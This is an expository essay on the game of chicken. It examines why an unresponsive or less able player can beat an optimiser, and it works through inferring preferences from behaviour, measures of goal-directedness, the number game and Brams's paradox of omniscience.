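# Why a less intelligent player can win at chicken, and the limits of that advantage

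## Chicken and the claim that a less able player can win

In game theory, chicken is a two-player game named after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road. Each driver does best by going straight while the other swerves and loses face. If neither swerves, they crash, which is the worst result for both. Biologists call the game hawk–dove and use it to study animals that contest food or territory. Political scientists have applied it to nuclear brinkmanship and other standoffs in which each side waits for the other to back down.

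Ability helps in most contests; the stronger chess player, for example, usually beats the weaker one. Chicken is unusual because a driver who cannot react to the opponent may do better than one who can. This follows almost entirely from the payoffs.

### The payoffs and the equilibria

The payoffs in the standard example come from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory. The first number in each cell is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

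| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The numbers measure how much each driver wants or dreads an outcome, so a crash is ten times as bad as losing face.

A best response is the move that gives a player the most, given what the other player does. If B swerves, A's best response is to go straight, for +1 instead of 0. If B goes straight, A's best response is to swerve, for −1 instead of −10. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Chicken has two equilibria in which the drivers simply pick a move. In one, A goes straight and B swerves, and in the other, B goes straight and A swerves. The other two outcomes are not equilibria, because either driver could have gotten +1 by going straight when both swerve, or −1 by swerving when both go straight.

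There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the drivers choose their moves at random with fixed probabilities. The textbook leaves it to the reader as an exercise, and the working is short. Suppose B goes straight with probability p. Then A can expect:

- from going straight: (1 − p)(+1) + p(−10) = 1 − 11p
- from swerving: (1 − p)(0) + p(−1) = −p

A will choose at random only if the two expected payoffs are equal, and 1 − 11p = −p gives p = 1/10. The game is symmetric, so in this equilibrium each driver goes straight one time in ten and has an expected payoff of −0.1. Out of 100 encounters, on average, both swerve in 81, only one swerves in 18, and 1 ends in a crash. Each driver's wins and humiliations cancel out, so the expected loss comes entirely from the crash. Both would do better if they agreed always to swerve, for 0 each, but then either would gain by going straight.

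The one-in-ten figure depends on the payoff for a crash. If that payoff is −C instead of −10, the same algebra gives p = 1/C. With a payoff of −1000, each driver goes straight one time in a thousand, and they collide about once in a million encounters.

The payoffs in chicken don't determine which equilibrium two drivers will reach. Textbooks assume that each driver knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows that the other knows all this too. Either move is still defensible given a suitable belief about the other driver, and it is unclear where that belief would come from. The economist Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, raised the same difficulty with two dynamite trucks that meet on a road wide enough for one. Each driver backs up only if he thinks the other won't, but what the other will do depends on what he thinks the first will do, and so on without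 end. The logic of the situation doesn't determine the outcome, but anything that fixes one driver's expectation about the other can, so Schelling looked for the outcome in the players' tactics.

### The 10% rule

A driver who can estimate p, the probability that the other will go straight, can also use the calculation for the mixed equilibrium to choose a move. Going straight has a higher expected payoff than swerving when 1 − 11p is greater than −p, which means p is below 1/10. So a driver should swerve if the other is more than 10% likely to go straight.

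| Chance that the other goes straight | Going straight pays | Swerving pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1 | 0 |
| 5% | +0.45 | −0.05 |
| 10% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 50% | −4.5 | −0.5 |
| 100% | −10 | −1 |

Going straight makes sense only if a driver is more than 90% sure that the other will swerve. A driver who has no idea what the other will do, and so puts the chance at one half, is far below that threshold and should swerve. The threshold is high because a crash is so much worse than swerving. If the payoff for a crash were only −2, the threshold would be 50%, and a driver would want much stronger evidence that the other will go straight before giving way. If a crash were less bad than the humiliation of swerving, going straight would be the best response to anything the other driver did, and the game would no longer be chicken.

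An optimiser is a player who predicts the other's move and chooses a best response to it. In the standard example, the optimiser follows the 10% rule when the prediction is uncertain.

### A rock on the accelerator

The simplest form of the claim comes from a discussion on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and decision theory. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gram_Stone, 2015) describes a number-picking game in which a perfect predictor earns less than the opponent whose choice it predicts. Readers replied that the game was closer to chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma. One reply gave an example without a predictor: "A literal rock can defeat any intelligent opponent at chicken", if the rock is resting on the gas pedal.

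With the standard payoffs, the encounter runs as follows.

1. The optimiser looks at the oncoming car and sees a rock on the accelerator and nobody at the wheel.
2. She concludes that the car will go straight. Her estimate of p is 1, or very near it if she allows for the rock slipping off.
3. At p = 1, going straight pays −10 and swerving pays −1.
4. She swerves. She gets −1, and the car with the rock in it ends up in the +1 position.

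She has no better option than this. Against a human driver, she could rev the engine and look determined, hoping to raise his estimate of the chance that she will go straight above 10%. That can't work on a rock, which makes no estimates. One can dispute whether an object without preferences wins anything, but the two cars end up in the reverse of the positions that a ranking by ability would suggest.

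The optimiser still made no mistake. Swerving was her best move, and a worse reasoner in her position might have got −10. If the other player's move is already fixed, the ability to find a best response can only help. She loses because the rock's fixed move is the one that leaves her nothing better than −1. Better prediction would not have helped her either. Another contributor to the LessWrong thread observed that God loses at chicken because he foresees that you will not swerve and must therefore swerve himself.

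The rock also removes the puzzle about the dynamite trucks. Two optimisers can reason in circles about each other's expectations, but an optimiser facing a rock only has to work out her best response to it. Her expected payoff falls from −0.1, in the mixed equilibrium against another optimiser, to −1, while the other side's payoff rises from −0.1 to +1.

A rock is the extreme case of an unresponsive player, one whose move stays the same whatever the other player does or seems about to do. It comes out ahead because it is unresponsive and its fixed move is to go straight. A car with its steering wheel lashed so that it turns off the road is just as unresponsive, but an optimiser who sees this will go straight and collect +1. The reply that introduced the rock also warned that people who make themselves dumber to gain this advantage face the same problems as with any other precommitment (fixing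 one's later move in advance so that one cannot or will not change it).

### What "less intelligent" can mean

A rock cannot predict, choose or act, but a human driver may lack just one of these abilities. Schelling made a similar point about irrationality in general. He argued that people can depart from rationality in many different ways, so they do not fall on a single scale from fully rational to fully irrational. His list includes inconsistent values, faulty calculation, an inability to receive messages and random influences on decisions.

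A driver may be unable to predict what the other will do because he sees badly, judges people badly, or doesn't understand the other's signals. This protects him from threats because, as Schelling noted, threatening mutual destruction is useless against an adversary too unintelligent to understand the threat. But he still has to choose a move, and if he is otherwise sensible and thinks the other is more than 10% likely to go straight, he will swerve. An optimiser who knows this will go straight. So a poor predictor gains only if something else has made him decide to go straight. In Gram_Stone's number game, that something is the weaker player's knowledge that the stronger one, whom he cannot simulate, will foresee any choice and adjust to it.

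A driver may see exactly what is coming and still be unable to weigh the outcomes and choose the best one. The textbook's example is Bob, who is insane and will go straight no matter what, even if it kills him. You know this, so you swerve, and Bob wins. Panic or bad judgement could have the same effect. Schelling imagined a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because the householder then has less reason to trust him to weigh the outcomes.

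A driver who is **unable to act**, because his steering has jammed or his reactions are too slow, may still predict well, reason well and badly want to swerve. An optimiser who knows he can't swerve treats him as she treats Bob. "Less intelligent" describes him poorly, since he might be the cleverest person on the road and would still get +1.

Since the rock has all three failings, the example cannot show which of them gives it the advantage. This hardly matters in a single encounter with an opponent who sees clearly, because once the driver is set on going straight and the opponent knows it, p is close to 1 and the optimiser swerves. The failings differ in what could still change the driver's move. A clear enough warning might get through to the poor predictor, and Bob might come to his senses, but a driver with jammed steering will crash unless the other car swerves.

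Schelling concluded from cases like these that greater intelligence or skill in debate is not always an advantage in bargaining and is often a disadvantage. He supported this with examples and reasoning rather than measurements. Examples are enough to refute the idea that ability always helps, but they are weak evidence that it often hurts, because a list of striking cases doesn't show how many ordinary ones it leaves out.

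### Where the rock loses

The rock wins only if the other driver sees it, works out that it won't swerve, and swerves in time. If the other driver is asleep, the cars crash and both players get −10. Two rocks crash every time, and each gets −10, a hundred times the loss that each of two optimisers expects in the mixed equilibrium. So a less able player can do better than an abler opponent, even though two less able players do far worse against each other than two able players do.

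The claim also depends on which version of chicken is being played. The LessWrong reply limited it to the version in which drivers swerve to avoid a collision, and explicitly excluded the one in which they race towards a cliff and whoever brakes closest to the edge wins. Skill decides the cliff version, because a driver has to judge speed, distance and the grip of the tyres. A car with a rock on the accelerator goes over the edge. Seeing the rock gives the other driver no reason to yield, because the car doesn't endanger him, and he can win even if he brakes early and clumsily.

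The film *Rebel Without a Cause* has another cliff-edge contest, in which the drivers jump out instead of braking. According to Turner Classic Movies' plot summary, two teenagers named Jim and Buzz drive stolen cars toward a cliff, and the first to jump out is the "chickie". Buzz's leather jacket catches on the door handle and he falls to his death in the car. *Pop Culture*, a web page of game-theory examples from films, treats the contest as ordinary chicken. The second driver to jump wins, both die if neither jumps, and there are two equilibria, each with one driver jumping early.

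That analysis holds only for drivers who can get out, because the winner also has to jump, a little later than the loser. Buzz was the last one in his car, so he won by the rules, but he died because Jim's jump did not keep Buzz's car from going over the cliff. In the swerving version, the danger to each driver is the other car, so the other driver can remove it by swerving.

The rock wins at chicken because an opponent who would go straight against a player likely to swerve does better to swerve against the rock. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who is stuck on one move doesn't change the other's best response, because each of the two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing whether or not the other confesses.

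## Whether a rock can win: having preferences and seeming to

The +1 in the payoff table measures how much a driver wants to go straight while the other swerves, and a rock doesn't want anything. Readers raised this objection in the LessWrong thread where the example appeared. One wrote that the rock has an advantage because it is indifferent between all outcomes and so has "nothing to lose", not because it is stupid. A later comment added that the verb "to win" implies preferences, so a rock can't win at chicken.

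The other side replied that the rock can be accurately described either as having no preferences or as having any preferences at all, including the payoffs of chicken, but no ability to act on them. An observer would see the car do the same thing either way. They concluded that the rock wins on every accurate description, and therefore that a player with the ordinary payoffs and zero intelligence wins at chicken.

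Having nothing to lose doesn't explain why the rock wins. A player who is indifferent between all outcomes has no reason to go straight, because every move is a best response. A car with its wheel lashed to turn off the road has no more to lose than the car with the rock in it, but it ends up with −1. A driver whose steering is jammed straight ends up with +1 despite having a great deal to lose.

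The point about the verb "win" is better. If a payoff of +1 measures how strongly a player wants an outcome, the player has to be capable of wanting it. If the rock has no preferences, only the optimiser's payoffs in the table mean anything. She can still get −1, so an able driver can do badly against a rock whether or not it has preferences, but it takes a further argument to show that the rock did well.

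The reply tried to supply that argument by ascribing the payoffs of chicken to the rock. These would be as-if preferences, which are ascribed to something because they fit its behaviour, whether or not it has any preferences. But too many different preferences fit the rock's behaviour. Suppose the rock has the payoffs of chicken with every sign reversed, and again can't act on them. It would then value a crash at +10 and the optimiser's swerve at −1, so it would lose when the optimiser swerved. This description predicts the car's movements just as accurately as the first.

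The objectors also complained that the same reasoning can turn any hazard into a player, so that a person who decides not to jump off a tall building has lost a game to gravity. The defenders answered that people already play chicken, for outcomes they care about, and that a human with bad judgement or slow reactions, or one who is panicking, could take the rock's place. This makes the claim much easier to defend, because it is now about people rather than rocks.

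### Three descriptions of a car that always goes straight

Suppose a car goes straight in every encounter. There may be nothing in it that has preferences. It may instead have a driver with ordinary preferences whose steering has jammed, or a driver in full control who doesn't mind crashing. For this second driver, going straight is worth +1 whether or not the other car swerves, while swerving is worth 0 or −1 as usual.

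| Description | Value of going straight if the other swerves | Value of going straight if the other goes straight | Move | What this side gains if the other swerves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences (the rock) | none | none | straight | nothing |
| Ordinary preferences, no ability (jammed steering) | +1 | −10 | straight | 11 |
| Full ability, unusual preferences (doesn't mind crashing) | +1 | +1 | straight | 0 |

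The optimiser should swerve in every row, so she can ignore the differences between them. A government facing a leader it thinks mad can also ignore these differences, provided it is sure what he will do.

Of the drivers in these rows, only the one with jammed steering is better off because the optimiser swerved. The driver who doesn't mind crashing would have got his +1 anyway. He is also a poor example of a less able player beating a more able one, since he is an optimiser himself, and going straight is his best response to either move. His case shows instead that unusual preferences can be an advantage.

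Nothing in the encounter itself tells an onlooker which row applies. Some changes to the game would.

| Change | Rock | Driver with jammed steering | Driver who doesn't mind crashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prize worth 5 for swerving | goes straight | goes straight | swerves |
| A button that takes the car safely off the road, for a payoff of 0 | goes straight | presses it unless the other is very likely to swerve | goes straight |
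| Working steering | goes straight | follows the 10% rule | goes straight |

With the prize, the driver who doesn't mind crashing gets 5 or 4 for swerving and still gets 1 for going straight, so he swerves. The driver with jammed steering wants the prize but can't swerve to collect it. The button helps him because he can press it without steering. If he stays on the road, his expected payoff is 1 − 11p, where p is the chance that the other car goes straight, so he leaves when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. He should stay and take the +1 against an opponent who has clearly seen the jammed steering.

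The rock goes straight in every row, but this doesn't prove that it has no preferences. In the LessWrong reply, the rock has the payoffs of chicken but no abilities, so it can't steer or press buttons. It would behave just like a rock with no preferences, whatever the road or the prizes. To tell the two apart, one would have to give the rock the ability to perceive, reason and act. That amounts to installing a driver, and whoever installed the driver would be deciding what the driver wanted. Repairing the jammed steering is different because the driver already had preferences, and the repair lets him act on them.

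### Why behaviour doesn't settle the matter

A general result underlies this dispute. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. They modelled a person as a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The observer sees only the resulting policy, which is the action the person takes in each situation, and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

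Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function is compatible with any policy. Their one-line proof pairs the reward function with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy. The car's policy is to go straight in every situation, and the following pairs all produce it.

- The reward is 0 for everything, and the planner outputs "straight" whatever the rewards are. This is the rock with no preferences.
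- The reward is 1 for going straight and 0 for swerving, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Now the rock is a flawless optimiser that loves going straight.
- The reward is −1 for going straight and 0 for swerving, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. Now it hates going straight and always does what it likes least.
- The rewards are the payoffs of chicken (divided by ten, because rewards in the paper run from −1 to 1), and the planner again outputs "straight" regardless. This is the version in the LessWrong reply.

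The first three pairs apply the paper's general examples to the rock. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate because anyone can construct them mechanically from any policy without learning anything about the person.

Choosing the simplest description does not identify a person's real goals. The paper measures a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying a planner to a reward function gives the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs add only a few instructions to the policy, so they are close to the minimum. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length, so a person's real goals and their exact opposites are about equally simple.

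For the rock, a preference for simplicity gives the answer that most people would give, which is that it wants nothing. "Always go straight" is a very short policy, and a reward of 0 adds next to nothing to its length, while the payoffs of chicken would add four numbers that aren't needed to describe the rock's behaviour. But the same preference favours a degenerate answer for a person, because a description of someone who wants nothing and just behaves in a certain way is also near the minimum length. A sensible description of someone with wants and weaknesses probably has to be longer, because it includes how strong each weakness is. One of the paper's examples is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account of that bias would have to explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

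The claim that any reward fits any policy is a theorem. The claim about the simplicity of degenerate pairs is also proved, but only for programming languages that can briefly express a handful of basic operations. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible description is longer. Their evidence is that people disagree about what is rational, change their minds about it, and have searched for a simple theory of it without success.

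The result also limits what the second table above can show. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further experiments add nothing. The prize, the button and the repair distinguish the three descriptions because each description specifies in advance what the driver can do. Otherwise, somebody could insist that the driver with jammed steering wants to crash, and that he swerves after the repair because he has a habit of doing what he dislikes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people rule out such stories using shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody can learn them from observation alone. Most people readily apply them to a driver who is screaming and hauling at a stuck wheel, but have no similar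 reason to apply them to a rock.

### Preferences as patterns and preferences as mental states

Economists and philosophers have long argued over whether a preference is anything more than a pattern in choices. Revealed preference theory holds that it isn't, so preferring tea to coffee just means choosing tea when both are on offer. In its crudest form, the theory would count whatever a thing does as what it prefers. The rock would then prefer to go straight, the car with the lashed wheel would prefer to turn off the road, and both would get what they prefer. An unresponsive player could never lose, so it would mean nothing to say that one had won.

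Few defenders of revealed preference theory hold so crude a view. A common criticism, pressed by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A driver who goes straight because she thinks the oncoming car has already turned off hasn't shown that she prefers a collision to swerving. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) argues that such criticisms show only that the theorist has to refer to the agent's state of mind when deciding which options the agent is choosing between, and that the theorist can still treat the preference itself as a matter of behaviour.

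That concession implies that the rock has no revealed preference, since revealing one requires choosing between options. The car could physically have turned, but nothing in it was choosing whether to turn. The driver with jammed steering had no options either, so his going straight also reveals nothing about what he wants. Evidence of his preferences has to come from elsewhere, such as his having braked at every junction on the way.

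Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers a different objection, that explaining choices by preferences is circular if preferences are just patterns in those choices. She relies on the view that a good explanation brings many facts under one account and need not identify a cause. By that standard, a dislike of crashing explains a good deal about the man who brakes at junctions, but a liking for going straight explains nothing about the rock, because it covers only the one fact it was inferred from.

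Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the rival view, mentalism, which holds that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena that scientists infer without observing directly, as they do with electrons. On this view, whether anything in the car has preferences is a question of fact, and a rock surely has none. Dietrich and List don't claim that economists should explain behaviour by brain processes, so a mentalist can attribute preferences to the driver without a brain scan.

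*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, a reply to Dietrich and List, argues that there is no sharp line between the two camps. It addresses the functionalist kind of mentalism, which defines a mental state by the part it plays in producing behaviour. It argues that claims about mental states defined this way are just claims about which inputs would lead to which outputs. On this view, saying that the driver with jammed steering wants to live means saying things such as that he would swerve if the wheel worked. Neither camp has to accept that a rock wins.

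### Tests for goals, applied to the rock

Computer scientists who want to know whether an AI system is pursuing a goal need a test that excludes rocks. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask whether it is simpler to describe a system by its reactions to inputs or by a goal. Newton's laws directly predict a falling stone's curved path, while the goal of reaching the ground leaves the curve unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

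Their method starts with even odds between the two kinds of description and then updates on what the system does. Chicken provides little evidence for that update. If a car has two possible moves, is always in the same situation, and is allowed one candidate goal for each move, the paper's formulas assign a record of going straight n times in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1) under both kinds of description. The odds therefore stay even however long one watches. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes the same criticism more generally, arguing that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, its policy is already so short that a goal can't shorten it.

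A later measure gives a definite but strange answer for the rock. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better one can predict its actions by assuming it is pursuing a given goal than by guessing at random. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right to find cheese. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2 and the highest score possible with two actions. If it does so 80% of the time, it scores 0.19.

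The same measure can be applied to the car, with the payoffs of chicken as the goal. Against an alert opponent who responds to whatever the car does, going straight yields +1 and swerving would yield −1, so the rock always takes the best action and scores 0.69, as high as the perfect mouse. If the opponent is asleep, going straight yields −10 and swerving would yield −1. The rock then always takes the worst action but still scores 0.69, because the measure gives a system that reliably gets the worst result the same score as one that reliably gets the best. But if one decides that swerving was never among the rock's possible actions, the maximum score is the logarithm of 1, which is 0. So the score depends on the same judgement about options that Thoma's theorist has to make before looking at the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure is highly sensitive to the choice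 of variables, and they treat the score as evidence about a system's goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise this kind of difficulty by replacing the mouse with a "cheese-craving stone". The stone can't move, so its optimal behaviour can't be distinguished from random behaviour. They allow that the earlier measure may already exclude the stone, since it doesn't count goals that a system can't affect. A rock on an accelerator is harder to exclude, because the car it drives affects the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. The rock's two scores of 0.69 and 0 are at least consistent with that conclusion.

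They also ask that a measure separate having a goal from being able to reach it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to do this by comparing a system's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. Full use scores 1 and random performance scores 0. A slow driver who makes full use of his limited abilities can therefore score 1 and still crash. The rock has no abilities, so using them fully is no different from using them randomly, and it fits the descriptions of both 0 and 1.

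These attempts may share a weakness. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that anyone who infers agency from outward behaviour alone makes behaviour the criterion for agency, and so can't tell an agent from an imitation. The paper recommends looking at the mechanism that produces the behaviour, which in a game of chicken means checking what is controlling the other car.

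### Who gains from the rock

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This test does exclude the rock, and it also helps identify the winner. Their own example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It is perfect for reducing the flow of water, but only by accident, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A thermostat also fails the test, because it would keep switching the heater on even if the heater had begun to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

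So whether anyone gains depends on how the rock got onto the accelerator. If it slid there when the car rolled down a hill, nobody does. The optimiser has avoided a hazard, much like the person who stays on the roof. She probably doesn't even lose 1, because that payoff stood for losing face, and nobody thinks a driver is a coward for avoiding an empty car. She loses something only if more than pride is at stake. For instance, one of the dynamite trucks in Schelling's example has to back up, which takes time whoever or whatever is driving the other truck. Biologists avoid the problem by counting payoffs in offspring, which an animal can gain without wanting anything, but a rock can't have offspring.

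Or suppose that somebody put the rock there, having bet on that car. The winner then has preferences, and by the test in *Discovering Agents* the rock and the person who placed it together make up an agent, because he would have kept his rock if he had known that the other driver was blind. But he is no less intelligent than his opponent. He predicted what she would do and chose the best tool, which makes him an optimiser who moved first. He also may not be playing chicken. If he is watching from the roadside, a crash costs him a car and a bet, and if he would rather lose both than see his car swerve, sending it straight is his best move whatever she does.

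Unlike a rock, a human driver who is slow, panicking or a poor judge can gain from winning, just as the driver with jammed steering can, because he wants to live and to win. He could say what he wants, and his other choices are consistent with that.

His weakness helps him only if it keeps him going straight, and panic or poor judgement could just as easily make him swerve. The description "less intelligent" best fits a driver who always underestimates the danger. Suppose he thinks there is only a 2% chance that the other driver will go straight. He then expects a payoff of 0.78 from going straight, so he does. If she knows that he reasons this way, she swerves, as he predicted, although he had no good grounds for the prediction. If she doesn't know, his confidence may well get him killed. By the 10% rule, always going straight earns him more than the mixed equilibrium's −0.1 only if other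 drivers swerve more than nine times in ten.

This supports a narrower version of the claim in the thread. A person can do better at chicken because he lacks an ability, if the lack keeps him going straight and his opponent recognises it. The sentence about a literal rock is best read as a vivid description of what the optimiser faces, since her choice is the same whatever is in the other car. Calling the rock the winner adds nothing to that description, and one could equally call it the loser if the signs of its supposed payoffs were reversed.

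The objection about gravity is also unconvincing when the player is a person. A slow driver can be compared with the driver he would be if he had quicker reactions, who could expect to do worse against the same opponent. Gravity allows no such comparison, because there is no abler version of it that would have harmed the jumper less.

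## Thought experiments in which the better predictor loses

The rock and the driver with jammed steering go straight because they can't do anything else. A weaker player who is free to choose any move can also win, if he knows that his opponent will predict his choice and adjust to it. Philosophers and decision theorists have invented several cases like this, and in most of them the opponent predicts perfectly.

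### The number game

Vladimir Slepnev described a game in 2011 in which the better predictor loses. Soares and Fallenstein retell it in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) as a problem for their research, which asks how an ideally rational artificial agent would make decisions. A human and an artificial agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. If the total is higher, neither gets anything. The agent can fully simulate the human, who has only heard that the agent is a very powerful predictor.

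The human reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, because $1 is then the most it can get. He writes 9, the agent writes 1, and he, the weaker predictor, gets nine times as much money. He is wise not to write 10, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0.

As in chicken, the payoffs don't determine who should get the better share. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 10 is an equilibrium, including 5 and 5.

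The agent follows updateless decision theory, which Dai (2009) proposed in the LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An updateless agent chooses the best policy, a complete plan of what to do after each possible observation, and follows it whatever it observes. It also treats its choice as determining the output of every copy or simulation of its reasoning, including any that other players use to predict it.

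This doesn't help the agent against a human who isn't simulating it. In the formal version that Soares and Fallenstein study, the agent would decide as follows.

1. It goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst, looking for a number that it can prove will earn each one.
2. It can simulate the human, so it can prove that he writes 9.
3. It finds no proof for any payoff from $10 down to $2, because writing anything above 1 takes the total over 10.
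4. It proves that writing 1 earns $1, so it writes 1.

A policy of never writing less than 5 might deter a human who knew about it, but this human knows only that the agent predicts well. Given that the human writes 9, the agent's reply is the best one available. Soares and Fallenstein still call the result "uncomfortable", because the agent seems to do worse by being a better predictor. They compare the human to a player who moves first.

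### How good the predictor has to be

The human can gain by writing the higher number even if the predictor is imperfect. In a two-move version of the game, from the LessWrong post that prompted the example of the rock, each player writes 1 or 2, and neither gets anything if the total is over 3. Suppose the predictor is right with probability q. If the human writes 2, he gets 2 when the predictor foresees it and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 2q. If he writes 1, he gets 1 whatever happens. He therefore does better on average by writing 2 if the predictor is right more than half the time.

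The bar is this low because a clash costs the human only the 1 that he could have had for certain. A crash in the standard example is much worse. Suppose that a driver faces a predictor that forecasts his move correctly with probability q and then plays its best response to the forecast. He can expect:

- from going straight: q(+1) + (1 − q)(−10) = 11q − 10
- from swerving: q(−1) + (1 − q)(0) = −q

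Going straight is better when 11q − 10 is greater than −q, which means that q is above 10/12, or 5/6.

| Chance that the predictor is right | Going straight pays | Swerving pays |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4.5 | −0.5 |
| 75% | −1.75 | −0.75 |
| 83.3% (5/6) | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| 90% | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| 99% | +0.89 | −0.99 |
| 100% | +1 | −1 |

At 90% accuracy, the driver expects −0.1, the same as in the mixed equilibrium against another optimiser. Between 83% and 90%, going straight is better for him than swerving, but he would rather face someone who couldn't predict him.

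The driver crashes only if he goes straight and the predictor wrongly expects him to swerve, so the worse a crash would be, the more accurate the predictor must be before he should go straight. If the payoff for a crash is −C, he should go straight only if the predictor's accuracy, q, is above C/(C + 2). With a crash payoff of −1000, the predictor has to be right more than 99.8% of the time. Against a perfect predictor, he should go straight however bad a crash would be, because it never happens.

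The 10% rule is for an opponent whose move doesn't depend on one's own. Here, a driver who swerves can expect the predictor to go straight, which makes swerving less attractive. The driver may therefore go straight even when there is nearly a one-in-six chance that the other car will too, without contradicting the rule.

Decision theorists disagree about whether he may reason this way if the predictor has already made its forecast. Under causal decision theory, which Soares and Fallenstein describe as the academic standard, one judges a choice only by what it causes, and a choice can't cause an earlier forecast. A driver who accepts this goes back to the 10% rule. If he is sure he will go straight, he puts the chance of the predictor going straight at 1 − q, so he keeps to his plan only if q is above 90%. If he expects to swerve, he will think the predictor is probably going straight, so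 swerving will look right. With a good enough predictor, causal reasoning supports whichever plan he already expects to follow, so it doesn't by itself tell him to go straight. This problem doesn't arise if the predictor reads his decision before moving, because the decision then causes the response.

The 5/6 figure also assumes that the predictor acts on every forecast. Suppose it starts with no idea what the driver will do and is right five times in six. When it forecasts a swerve, it can be only 83% sure, but the 10% rule requires more than 90% before going straight. It would do better to always swerve, and a driver who knew this could go straight and score +1 every time.

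### Brams's paradox of omniscience

The political scientist Steven Brams had reached a similar result in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter published in 1983. He sets an ordinary person against a superior being that is omniscient in the sense that it knows the other player's choice in advance. Brams ranks each player's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) instead of measuring payoffs. In chicken, both players get 3 if both swerve and 1 if they crash. If only one goes straight, that player gets 4 and the other gets 2.

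If the person goes straight, the superior being foresees it and must choose between 2 for swerving and 1 for crashing, so he swerves. If the person swerves, the superior being goes straight and the person gets 2. A person who knows this will go straight. Brams notes that the result requires both that the superior being is omniscient and that the person knows it.

In the standard example, the predictor loses only if the driver knows about its ability. Suppose a perfect predictor keeps its ability secret and meets a driver who goes straight one time in ten, as in the mixed equilibrium. In ten games it gets +1 nine times and −1 once, an average of +0.8. If the driver learns that it can predict him, he goes straight every time and the predictor gets −1. The driver also has to be right that his opponent can predict him. Gizmodo's *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken* has a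 space explorer challenge an all-knowing alien to a contest in shuttles, and ends with a joke that the explorer may get himself killed.

Brams also counted the games with this feature. There are 78 different two-by-two games in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties, if games that differ only by swapping rows, columns or players count as the same. In six of them, including chicken, the ordinary player gets his best outcome and the player known to be omniscient gets an inferior one. In two more, the ordinary player comes out ahead with only his second-best outcome, and both players would prefer another outcome that they can't reach. So the paradox affects at most about a tenth of the possible games, though real conflicts may be of these types more or less often than that.

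In chicken, the superior being loses because the other player knows of his ability to predict. A secret predictor has the same information about the future and benefits from it, so Brams's suggestion that the loss could be regarded as a drawback of having that information isn't quite right for this game.

Brams avoided the problem by changing the rules, an idea he later developed into what he calls the theory of moves. Under the new rules, the players' first choices only set a starting position. The players can then take turns to move or stay, and each looks ahead to where the moves will lead. Suppose both drivers are swerving, for a payoff of 3 each, and A considers going straight.

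1. A switches to going straight, which would give A 4 and B 2 if the game stopped there.
2. B switches to going straight too, which puts both of them at 1.
3. A gives way, because 2 is better than 1.
4. B now has 4 and stays.

A can see that switching to going straight would end with a 2, so A keeps swerving and gets 3, and so does B. Both swerving is therefore stable for players who look far enough ahead, although it isn't an equilibrium of ordinary chicken. The superior being is no longer stuck with 2, because if a person goes straight, he can go straight too until the person gives way.

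This works only if the players can reach the crash outcome and then leave it. Two governments may be able to withdraw from threatening positions, but two drivers can't undo a collision. The resolution also requires the opponent to give way at the third step, so it fails against a rock, which never gives way. *Theory of Moves*, a textbook chapter on the method, explains that the method doesn't use probabilities or expected values. A crash gets the same rank whether it is twice or a thousand times as bad as swerving, so the method has no counterpart to the 5/6 threshold. Brams also describes a second paradox, likewise affecting six games, which moves may not resolve.

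Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues against Brams that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, and that other divine properties are also strategic liabilities in these games. He also describes a case in which omniscience is an asset. Players who each try to bring about the best outcome for the others can make the outcome worse for everyone, and an omniscient player would avoid this.

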